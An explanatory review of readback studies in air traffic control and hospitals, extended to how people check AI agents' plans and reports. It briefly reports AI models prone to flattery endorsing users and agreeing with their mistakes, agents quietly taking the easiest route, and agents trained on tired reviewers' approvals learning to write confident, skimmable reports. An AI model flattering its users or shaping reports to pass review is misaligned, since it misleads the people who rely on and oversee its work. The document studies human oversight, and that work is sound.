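Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet, but the pilot hears 5,000 and reads back "descending to five thousand". The controller compares this with the intended altitude, notices the difference and repeats the instruction, and the pilot reads back the correct altitude. This corrects the error within seconds, but any of these steps could have failed.

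A controller can say the wrong thing, or say it to the wrong aircraft. In the tower recordings, a controller addressed flight 1471 of one airline when he meant flight 1471 of another. The pilot he meant replied "1471, good day", which didn't reveal the mistake because it left out the airline, but the controller recognised the pilot's voice. Speaking quickly also causes problems. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) describes a laboratory test by Bürki-Cohen in which one controller gave the same complex instructions at two speeds. Pilots read back wrongly or asked to repeat 5% of the instructions at 156 words a minute and 12% at 210.

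The pilot may repeat only part of the message, or none of it. Pilots talking to control towers read back 28% of messages in full and 37% in part. They answered 27% with only an acknowledgement such as "roger" and 7% with a microphone click, which left the controller no readback to check. On routes between airports, Cardosi found errors in 2% of partial readbacks and fewer than 1% of full ones, so pilots who repeat less may also have taken in less. A number without a label can also be ambiguous. "Roger, 230" doesn't show whether the pilot took 230 as an altitude, a heading or a speed, so Cardosi and colleagues prefer "climbing to 230".

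Controllers often fail to notice a wrong readback. Tower controllers missed 7 of 19 (37%), and controllers guiding aircraft between airports missed 3 of 27 (11%), though with so few errors the gap could be due to chance. *Analysis of Problems in Routine Controller-Pilot Communication* (Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, 1993) found that controllers handling traffic arriving at and leaving airports corrected only about half of the wrong readbacks.

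Most of the misses in the towers involved taxi instructions, and three of the seven messages ended with an instruction to switch to the ground controller's frequency. The tower controller had nearly finished with those aircraft and may already have been thinking about the next one.

Someone who notices a mismatch still has to clear it up. In tower communications, pilots answered 81 times with a different call sign (the name that identifies a flight) from the one the controller had used, and in about half of these cases neither person resolved it. Nearly all the mismatches were harmless, but in one case flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and the crew behind accepted a landing clearance meant for the crew in front. Checking the runway in their readback wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because it was the correct runway for both flights.

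If silence counts as approval, a pilot can't tell whether the controller heard a correct readback or wasn't listening. The hospital version of the procedure in *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), also requires the sender to confirm that the receiver understood. Even after that confirmation, the receiver can do something else. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* (Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues, 2012) lists correct readbacks followed by the wrong action among the recurring errors in aviation.

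Cardosi and colleagues analysed 386 incident reports that pilots, controllers and others had filed voluntarily. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read the instruction back wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. In 25%, the lack of a readback contributed. In 18%, the controller didn't notice their own mistake when the pilot read it back accurately, or didn't correct a pilot who announced a wrong intention. People seldom report an error that someone corrects on the spot, so these percentages don't show how often each failure happens in ordinary traffic.

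### How many misunderstandings get through

The tower figures give a rough estimate of how many misunderstandings survive readback. Pilots read back 65% of messages at least in part, and controllers noticed and corrected 12 of the 19 wrong readbacks, or 63%. If pilots read back misunderstood messages at the same 65% rate, readback catches 0.65 × 0.63, or about 41%, of misunderstandings and leaves about 59% uncorrected.

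Out of 1,000 misunderstandings, pilots would say 650 aloud in their readbacks, and controllers would never hear the other 350. Of the 650, controllers would notice about 410 and miss 240. Even if controllers noticed every wrong readback, 35% of misunderstandings would go uncorrected. If pilots read back everything but controllers listened no better, 37% would go uncorrected.

This estimate assumes that pilots misunderstand messages equally often whether or not they read them back. Pilots talking to a tower rarely read back the simplest messages, which they are probably least likely to misunderstand, so the true share may be below 59%. But pilots may also say "roger" instead of reading back a message they didn't quite catch, which would raise the share.

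The estimate also assumes that a partial readback includes the item the pilot misunderstood. If partial readbacks never included it, c would fall to 0.28 and 82% of misunderstandings would go uncorrected. The 65% is uncertain even if the assumption holds, because the tower study's readback rates by message length imply that pilots read back only about half of all messages. Setting c to 0.5 would leave 68% uncorrected.

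Nineteen errors are too few to estimate d precisely. They are compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from 38% to 84%, which would leave between 45% and 75% of misunderstandings uncorrected. The analysts also had to decide which wrong readbacks reflected a real misunderstanding. They left out a pilot who was told to cross runway 29 left and read back 29 right, which the controller didn't challenge. The pilot had just landed on 29 right, so they concluded that he had misspoken.

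The table shows how much the result depends on the setting and on what counts as a readback.

| Figures used | c | d | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, full and partial readbacks | 0.65 | 0.63 | 59% |
| Towers, full readbacks only | 0.28 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Tower readbacks, with the detection rate from routes between airports | 0.65 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Arrivals and departures, from Morrow and colleagues | 0.87 to 0.97 | about 0.5 | 52% to 57% |

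The last row uses Morrow and colleagues' finding that 3% to 13% of pilots' acknowledgements had a partial or missing readback, depending on the facility. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix report lower rates of full readback for the same kind of traffic, though the rate rose from 60% in a 1996 study to more than 82% in 2004. If controllers corrected half of the wrong readbacks in both periods, that rise would have cut the uncorrected share from 70% to 59%.

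These shares are large, but the number of misunderstandings is small. With c at 0.65, the 19 wrong readbacks imply about 29 misunderstandings in 48 hours of tower tape. About 17 of them went uncorrected, or roughly one every three hours. Pilots also asked controllers 78 times to repeat all or part of a message. The formula excludes these requests because the pilots already knew they had missed something.

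An uncorrected misunderstanding doesn't always cause harm, because someone may notice it later. For example, the controller who missed the pilot's wrong heading of 120 had to correct the aircraft's course afterwards.

### Errors caught in hospitals

Medical laboratories telephone a doctor or nurse when a test result suggests that a patient is in danger. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004), in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, asked the people who took such calls at three healthcare organisations to repeat the message. The readbacks exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Asking for the readback and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error caught. That is worthwhile if even a few of the errors would have changed a patient's treatment.

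A South African hospital monitored readbacks for a month and found errors in 51 of 472 calls (10.8%). Part of the difference may come from what the callers asked people to repeat. About two thirds of the errors at the South African hospital involved the patient's folder number, and only 6% involved the patient's name. A long number is easy to get wrong, and a mistake in it could put a correct result in another patient's file.

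Both studies counted only the errors that a readback exposed, so they can't show how many wrong readbacks the callers failed to notice. Neither compared these calls with similar calls made without a readback, and some recipients might have discovered their mistake anyway, for instance when they looked up the patient. The results therefore show that readback finds errors, but not how much it reduces the number that reach patients.

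A small study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital measured errors before and after doctors started using readback. During ward rounds, a senior doctor gave orders aloud and a junior doctor typed them into a computer. According to MDedge's *Readback System Eliminates Errors At Ohio Hospital*, a doctor audited the orders on five consecutive days without the junior doctors' knowledge and found errors in 7 of 77 (9.1%). Most were dosage errors that would not have affected safety, but two orders were for the wrong drug. The junior doctors then began reading the orders back before leaving the patient's room, which added less than 90 seconds per patient. A second five-day audit found no errors in 75 orders.

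Chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 2% of the time. But finding no errors in 75 orders is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, so the study doesn't show that readback eliminated errors. It also had no comparison group, and junior doctors who knew they would have to read an order aloud may have typed it more carefully. In that case, the procedure would have prevented some errors rather than caught them.

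It also matters whether the doctors read the order back from the screen or from memory, because someone who repeats the right drug from memory can still type the wrong one. *Verbal Medical Order Errors Reduced to Zero*, from Cincinnati Children's, places the readback before the order was entered in one passage and after it in another. A rule for 2009 from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, avoids this problem by requiring the receiver to write the message down before reading it back. *Learning from aviation safety* (Stahel, 2008) quotes the rule and urges surgeons to adopt readbacks more widely.

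Readback may also help the receiver remember the message. In 88 simulated emergencies, researchers gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient and had them call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. Video recordings showed how the anaesthetist responded each time someone mentioned a fact. Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know a fact they had read back as one that drew no spoken response, and 3.16 times as likely to know one they had answered in another way.

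If these are odds ratios, as is common in such analyses, the difference is smaller than it sounds. If anaesthetists knew a fact 50% of the time without responding, they would know it 89% of the time after a readback and 76% of the time after another kind of spoken reply. The anaesthetists also chose how to respond, so they may have read back the facts they were already paying attention to. In that case, their attention would explain part of the better memory.

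Randomised trials could settle the question of cause, but few exist. For a master's thesis, Aas (2024) systematically reviewed trials that trained healthcare staff in closed-loop communication, the usual medical term for confirming a message by repeating it. The search found 1,493 records, but only four trials qualified, with 197 participants in total. All four compared practice simulations with and without blindfolds, which presumably make people rely on speech.

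Most of the trials found that the blindfolded groups used closed-loop communication more often, though one found no significant difference. Two found fewer communication errors, but most trials found no significant improvement in how well teams did their tasks. Aas rated the certainty of the evidence on how often people used the technique as very low. The trials tested a way of teaching readback, so they can't show how the same team would have done without readback.

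### Counting readbacks instead of errors

Many medical studies measure only whether people use readback. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* summarises a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of telephone calls about critical results included a readback. That is much higher than the 65% in the control towers and would give a high value of c. But the survey figure does not measure d, because a caller can ask for a readback and then not listen to it.

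Readback is less common in emergencies. In *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* (2025), Ryan, Williams and colleagues observed 186 spoken orders for badly injured patients at a US hospital. A student standing within five feet of the doctor in charge noted whether each order was audible, whether it contained the necessary details and whether someone repeated it. Someone repeated 73.5% of the drug orders and 62% of the blood orders. Ryan and colleagues also cite a study of injured children in which the figure was only 26%.

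The orders were often incomplete. Only 14% of the drug orders included the drug's name, the dose and the route (how the drug is given, such as by injection into a vein). The route may have been obvious to the team, since patients in this state usually get drugs through a vein, and 58% of the orders included both the name and the dose. But about a quarter lacked the drug's name, as in an order to give "another 50 mcg". A nurse could repeat that order perfectly and still pick up the wrong drug.

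None of the 21 blood orders specified both the product and the blood type, although someone repeated 13 of them. Ryan and colleagues did the study because an incomplete order had led to a young woman with O-negative blood receiving O-positive blood. They didn't count the errors that followed the orders they observed, so the study can't show whether repeating an order prevented errors.

Prabhakar and colleagues sent an opinion survey to 180 people who worked in or around the operating theatres of a Denver hospital, and 92 replied. Among respondents, 84% agreed that readbacks would significantly reduce communication errors, and 62% saw lack of time as a barrier. About 65% thought that surgical staff already used readbacks appropriately, even though the hospital used them only for critical test results. About half of those invited didn't reply, and the invitations came from the office of Stahel,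 who had already called publicly for readbacks in surgery. The survey suggests that many staff would accept readbacks, but it doesn't show that readbacks work.

### Errors that a correct readback leaves in place

A pilot can read back a wrong instruction perfectly. Cardosi and colleagues write that the readback still lets the controller hear the instruction again and check that "the controller gave it right". This can catch slips of the tongue. A controller who meant 6,000 feet but said 5,000 can notice that the readback doesn't match the intended altitude, although the incident reports show that controllers sometimes miss the error.

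The argument doesn't work if the controller meant to say 5,000 but had overlooked another aircraft at that height. The readback then matches what the controller intended, so nothing prompts the controller to check again.

Expectation is harder to guard against, because it can affect both people. The tower pilot who read back runway 16 right had apparently expected that runway, and the controller who has just said "16 left" expects to hear those words back. A readback is therefore least likely to catch an error when the wrong version sounds much like the right one. Cardosi and colleagues recommend that controllers check the readback against their written notes on the flight. This should help, because the notes don't change with what the controller expects to hear, but a busy controller may not look at them.

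Pilots can also ask for a repeat when they are unsure. In the tower study, each request counts as a possible error averted, and the pilots on the tapes asked for repeats four times as often as they gave wrong readbacks. Cardosi and colleagues note that researchers were already warning pilots in the 1980s not to read back a doubtful instruction in the hope that the controller would correct it. But this advice helps only pilots who have doubts, and a pilot who heard the runway they expected will usually feel sure of it.

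People can also read back words without really listening to them. LeRoy Cook, a flight instructor with more than 17,000 flying hours, argues in Plane and Pilot's *Hearing and Doing* that pilots do this with long strings of instructions. He says a pilot can read back permission for a visual approach and an instruction to report again three miles out, and still think they have permission to land. Cook also mentions a crew in Houston who took "line up and wait" as permission to take off and clipped the tail of a landing aircraft.

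Cook's column is one pilot's opinion and contains no error counts. He blames part of the problem on rules that made messages longer after earlier mistakes, so requiring more readbacks could make pilots listen less carefully to each message. Supporters of readback can reply that a pilot who says only "roger" may be listening no better, and the controller can't tell. In the simulated emergencies, anaesthetists were more likely to know facts they had read back than facts they had responded to in another way, which gives this reply some support.

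Asking the receiver to say what they are about to do might make a readback less mechanical. A nurse who hears "hang a unit of blood" could answer "one unit of O-negative packed red cells", so the doctor could correct the choice of blood before the nurse fetches it. But fixed wording makes a changed word easier to hear. The studies here didn't compare the two kinds of readback.

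## Does readback work between a person and an AI agent?

An agent can read back a task by restating it before starting work, which can expose a misunderstanding. A reviewer can also restate the agent's report before accepting it, which can expose a misreading, but neither kind of readback shows that the report is true.

No published trial seems to have asked people to read back an agent's report and then counted the errors they missed. The case for this kind of readback is therefore an inference, mostly from experiments in which people had to stop and think before accepting an AI system's advice on a single decision.

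### One task, two readbacks

Suppose the office manager asks for a room, and the agent replies, "You want the cheapest room near the station for 40 people for two days." She'll agree because those are her own words, but she won't learn how the agent understood them. A useful readback includes the choices the agent is about to make, such as "I'll assume chairs in rows and compare prices before tax." She can then ask for desks before the agent books anything.

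When the report arrives, she restates it as "The Mill Room costs £4,300 including tax." The agent can correct her, since its prices are before tax. She could also say that she accepts the report because the Mill Room is the cheapest of three venues. If she looks for all three prices to check this, she'll find only two.

| Error | Agent restates the task | Manager restates the report | Manager gives her reason |
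|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs in rows when the course needs desks | Caught, if the agent mentions seating | Caught only if she restates the seating | Caught only if seating is part of her reason |
| Manager thinks £4,300 includes tax | Missed | Caught, if the agent corrects her | Caught only if tax is part of her reason |
| "Cheapest of three" with only two prices | Missed | Missed | Caught, if she looks for the third price |
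| £25 is the half-day catering price | Missed | Missed | Caught only if she opens the price list |

Neither readback catches the error in the catering price. The agent hasn't seen the price list before the work starts, and afterwards it would only confirm its own figure. Giving a reason helps only if it leads the manager to check the source.

The second direction also depends on the agent's hearback. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI models prone to flattery endorsed users more often than human judges of the same situations did. An agent with that habit might simply agree that £4,300 includes tax.

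### Questions before and during the work

In the aquarium task, a prompt from the agent helped one participant notice its assumption about where the family lived.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) studied conversation between people and agents on a larger scale. In a shared workspace, a person and an agent could both edit the work and message each other at any time. Real users planned trips, analysed tables of data and wrote reviews of earlier research. They preferred the work of the best collaborative agents to that of agents working alone in 86% of comparisons for trips, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research reviews.

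Clarifying questions can explain only part of the benefit, because users could also correct the work or do some of it themselves. Shao and colleagues also found that the agents had communication failures in 65% of the cases with real users and failed to keep track of the situation in 40%. Not every communication failure involves a misunderstood task, so restating the goal wouldn't have prevented all of them.

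Conversation can also make an agent perform worse. In a second set of tests, a language model played the user and held back some preferences that the agent could discover by asking. Agents had a limited number of steps. GPT-4o finished 87% of the travel plans when working alone and 75% when it could talk to the simulated user. The finished plans were slightly better with conversation (an average score of 0.64 out of 1, up from 0.59), but in data analysis the score fell from 0.41 to 0.31. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

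Some evidence also supports showing people the agent's assumptions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which a system broke data-analysis tasks into smaller goals and assumptions that people could edit. This made people better at checking and steering the results. This approach resembles the more useful readback in the venue example, because it shows the person choices that weren't in the original request.

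An agent can also restate its understanding partway through a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that earlier research found users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, because one early error can spread and force a restart. This preference doesn't show that users catch more errors that way. But a readback during the work can include facts the agent didn't have at the start. If the agent notices that the Mill Room has two catering prices, it can tell the manager which one it plans to use, but it won't raise the question if it misses the discrepancy.

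### Approving a plan in advance

Many agents show the user a plan before they start, which is a longer kind of readback. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. Half of the participants could edit the agent's plan. Separately, half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

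Three of the original plans had flaws and three were sound. The table shows how many of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, and how often the agent got the right result without human involvement.

| Task | Original plan | People who trusted it | Right result without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
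| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. Their d′ was about zero, meaning their distrust didn't distinguish flawed plans from sound ones. Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, though, because the agent usually paid the credit card bill anyway.

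The currency task is clearer, because its plan failed every time. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Someone who compared the plan with the request would have found both transactions and might reasonably have approved it. To spot the flaw, they had to remember the one-action limit, which the researchers had explained in a tutorial.

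This suggests that people can judge an agent's understanding of the goal more easily than its method. The manager knows whether she needs desks, but may not know whether a particular series of software actions will book the room. Even a correct plan can lead to the wrong result. In the Japan task, the agent often followed a correct plan but chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so most didn't just click through. Their edits raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but they also made good plans worse. When people could edit the alarm plan and the agent then ran without supervision, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 95% when nobody could edit the plan.

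Across all six tasks, the agent got the right result 54% of the time with no human involvement, 47% when people could only edit the plan, and 56% when they could both edit the plan and correct each action. These differences were not statistically significant. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People who both edited plans and corrected actions needed longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected half hour.

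The experiment may underestimate how much approving a plan helps in ordinary use. The researchers gave participants their tasks, so participants had only a written description to compare with the plan. People who set their own tasks also know things they didn't write down, such as whether a course involves laptops. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and a current agent's plans would probably have fewer flaws like those in the currency task.

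### Thinking before accepting advice

Experiments on AI advice offer indirect evidence about the second direction. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

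In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other versions used cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt people before they can accept advice. One made people give their own answer first, then let them change it. Another made them wait 30 seconds, and a third hid the advice until they clicked a button. The figures below are for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

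| | Advice shown at once | Forcing versions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was right (calculated) | 72% | 67% | 40% |
| How complex the system seemed, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 | 3.19 |

The third row is a rough calculation from the overall averages. It suggests that forcing also made people reject slightly more correct advice, about 33%, up from 28%. They rejected 52% of the wrong advice, up from 36%. This raises d′ from about 0.2 to about 0.5, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more suspicious.

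When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing versions still did much worse than people with no AI. If a wrong decision counts only when someone copied both the AI's ingredient and its replacement, the share of wrong decisions fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. People also found the forcing versions more complex. They liked and trusted them slightly less, though those two differences weren't statistically significant.

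None of the three forcing versions asked people to restate the advice or explain why they accepted it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting 30 seconds. The improvement may have come from having time to think. If so, a readback would help only if people used it to think.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the whole solution did better still. Withholding information to make people think can therefore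 backfire when they need it to find the error.

In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A manager who has just written that her decision depends on the catering price is more likely to check that price if the price list is one click away.

### Questioning the assumptions behind a draft

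*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking reviewers for their reasons. In the experiment, 214 people used an AI system for writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. A fourth group went straight to the draft.

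The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the "what if" questions brought no clear benefit and may have made things worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users might pick the less effective one.

This is the best experimental support for asking about assumptions before someone accepts an AI system's work. But the participants reviewed drafts, which they could judge partly by reading them. An agent's report also describes actions and facts outside the report, and a reviewer who questions an assumption about those still has to find out whether it's true.

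### Restating the report or defending the decision

People don't always know what an agent did, even after reviewing its work. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed a finished task through an ordinary chat recalled 78% of the agent's major steps, compared with 94% for people who saw the steps laid out as a workflow. A readback might show chat users which steps they missed and prompt them to look again.

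A reviewer who knows which steps an agent took may still not know whether they were right. In one of the study's tasks, a CV contained a fictional location, and the agent treated it as a real place in Europe. A reviewer could recall that the agent had read the CV and classified the location, and still accept the result.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose making people question their decisions. At high-stakes moments, the software would show a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" or "What evidence would change your mind?" They suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which would make them less likely to adopt the agent's answer as their starting point and would leave a record for others to audit. The paper appeared in August 2026 and argues for these measures without testing them.

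It mainly argues that overseeing automation gradually weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. If a developer also trains an agent on users' approvals, tired reviewers could teach the agent to write confident reports that are easy to skim. Asking reviewers a question when they approve something would interrupt that cycle.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that these won't be enough because people rarely study every detail and explanations can be wrong.

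A harder problem is that a tired reviewer may answer the proposed questions badly. Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, audits and errors planted to test reviewers still work when a reviewer's judgement has declined. They don't include the questions among these measures, and they recommend using several measures together.

To answer the questions, reviewers also have to work out what to check, which they find difficult. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a silent defect hadn't worked out what to test. If the manager is asked what her approval depends on, she might say that the catering price covers a full day, which would lead her to check the price list. She might just as easily say that the room is available on both dates, and never look at the catering.

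If the manager writes down what she expects before reading the report, she could catch some of the errors that pass both kinds of readback. Suppose she paid £5,500 for a similar course last year and writes down that figure. A total of £4,300 would then look low, so she would have a reason to check the catering price. If she has never booked a course before, her figure would be a guess, and a wrong total might reassure her just because it was close to that guess.

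## Do structured summaries help reviewers find errors?

Structured summaries seem to help people check an agent's work faster, but it isn't clear that they help people catch more errors. Two small experiments compared a new interface for checking web agents with an ordinary one. Reviewers missed about as many errors with the new interface but felt more confident. The larger studies come from hospitals, where errors sometimes fell after doctors adopted a fixed format for handing over patients. Those doctors usually also received training and began repeating information back, so we can't attribute the improvement to the format alone.

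### Three formats for an agent's work

In their second study of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve people questions that the agent had already answered, and asked whether each answer was right. Participants saw three kinds of summary:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
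- A specification listed the requirements for a right answer, with ticks based on the agent's log, and the assumptions behind the answer.

For a question about Friday train fares, one requirement would be that the agent searched for Friday trains. For a question about museum membership, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants could open the full trace whichever format they had.

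| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the specification on both wrong and correct answers, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. But each format was tested on different questions, and the errors in the specification's questions may have been easier to find. There were also so few judgements that, even if all were independent, the gap between 9 and 15 out of 23 would be compatible with anything from no real difference to one of more than 50 percentage points.

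Participants also took about a third longer with the specification than with the other formats. They turned to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Some found the specification's list hard to connect with what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest this difficulty may have made people think harder. If so, a version of the list that was easier to follow might lose some of its benefit.

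### Adding the list to the trace

The interface for the third study combined the most promising features. It listed requirements and assumptions below the agent's answer, and clicking one took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the agent hadn't found enough information.

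Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the questions across the two interfaces, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per question, could search the web, and had to answer yes or no.

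| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
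| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For example, participants who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The standard deviation of those times was about 62 seconds, so the difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, or 0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

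These labels can mislead when the intervals are this wide. The interval for the time to reject a wrong answer runs from roughly 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain.

Only the interval for confidence in accepted wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does. The researchers calculated nine effects, and if the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 37% chance of at least one interval excluding zero even if the interface changed nothing. The rise in misplaced confidence is plausible, especially since other studies have found similar rises, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for it.

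The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a miss rate of 46%. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they accepted every correct answer, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary display.

Participants' confidence also became less useful for deciding which answers to recheck. With the ordinary display, they were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a manager could have asked someone to recheck the low-confidence approvals. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. Each interface had only eleven misses, so this pattern needs replicating too.

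The experiment may have missed some benefit. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Someone who would otherwise accept an answer without reading it might gain more from a good summary than these participants did, but a bad summary might also reassure them more easily.

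### What reassures people and what makes them check

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows the steps but little of how the agent carried them out. The office manager's agent looked up prices, added them and picked the lowest total, as she would have done. A flowchart of those steps would look the same whether £25 was the catering price for a half day or a full day.

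Visible evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". When a claim had several screenshots, five participants didn't look at them all. In the third study, people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as sums, and missed errors elsewhere.

The green ticks were also based on the agent's own account, and the researchers suspect they added to the false confidence. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". But the researchers didn't test the interface without ticks, so they can't separate the effect of the ticks from that of the highlights, links and lists.

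Listed assumptions can draw attention to choices that the reader might never have noticed. Six participants in the second study praised them, and two used them to find errors. They can also expose an agent's habit of taking the easiest route. Magentic-UI assumed that a family lived in Washington state when it looked up prices for a children's museum, which shows all its prices on one page. It assumed that the family lived elsewhere when it looked up prices for the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box. Someone who reads "assumes you don't live in Washington" can correct it without knowing how the website works.

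A short list of assumptions is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the agent made few choices of its own or that the summary left some out. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions, which seems sensible.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. One ranked the specification first because it showed this, and said the other formats conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". In the venue report, a yellow question mark beside "cheapest venue near the station" would flag the missing Park Hotel price next to the claim it undermines. A green tick there would make the contradiction harder to notice.

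### Showing the pages behind an answer

Another approach is to show reviewers the agent's sources as it saw them. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, highlights the relevant parts, and restores the agent's search terms and filters, which an ordinary link may not do. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in nearby Highland Park. With HANSEL, the user can see the wrong location on the page, change it and get new results with the agent's other filters still in place.

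The researchers had first examined 96 runs by web agents to see how much a reviewer needed to read. The average run had about twelve steps and five pages. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages helped show how the agent had reached its answer. The rest were mainly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Fourteen people from a research university then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four and a standard display with source links for the other four, and could read the full trace with both. They had to submit the right answer, so noticing an error wasn't enough.

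| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Average time to a right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort, out of 7 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time, effort and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. Participants often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser when they had source links, but with HANSEL they reached half of their right answers without leaving the interface. Some used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether it had done them correctly. Like people in the Magentic-UI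 studies, they judged the process by whether it looked reasonable.

Across this experiment and the third Magentic-UI study, people dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. If those judgements were independent, the true effect could range from about 15 percentage points worse to 23 points better. The two studies also defined success differently, so this range is only a rough guide. A useful improvement is possible, but neither study demonstrated one.

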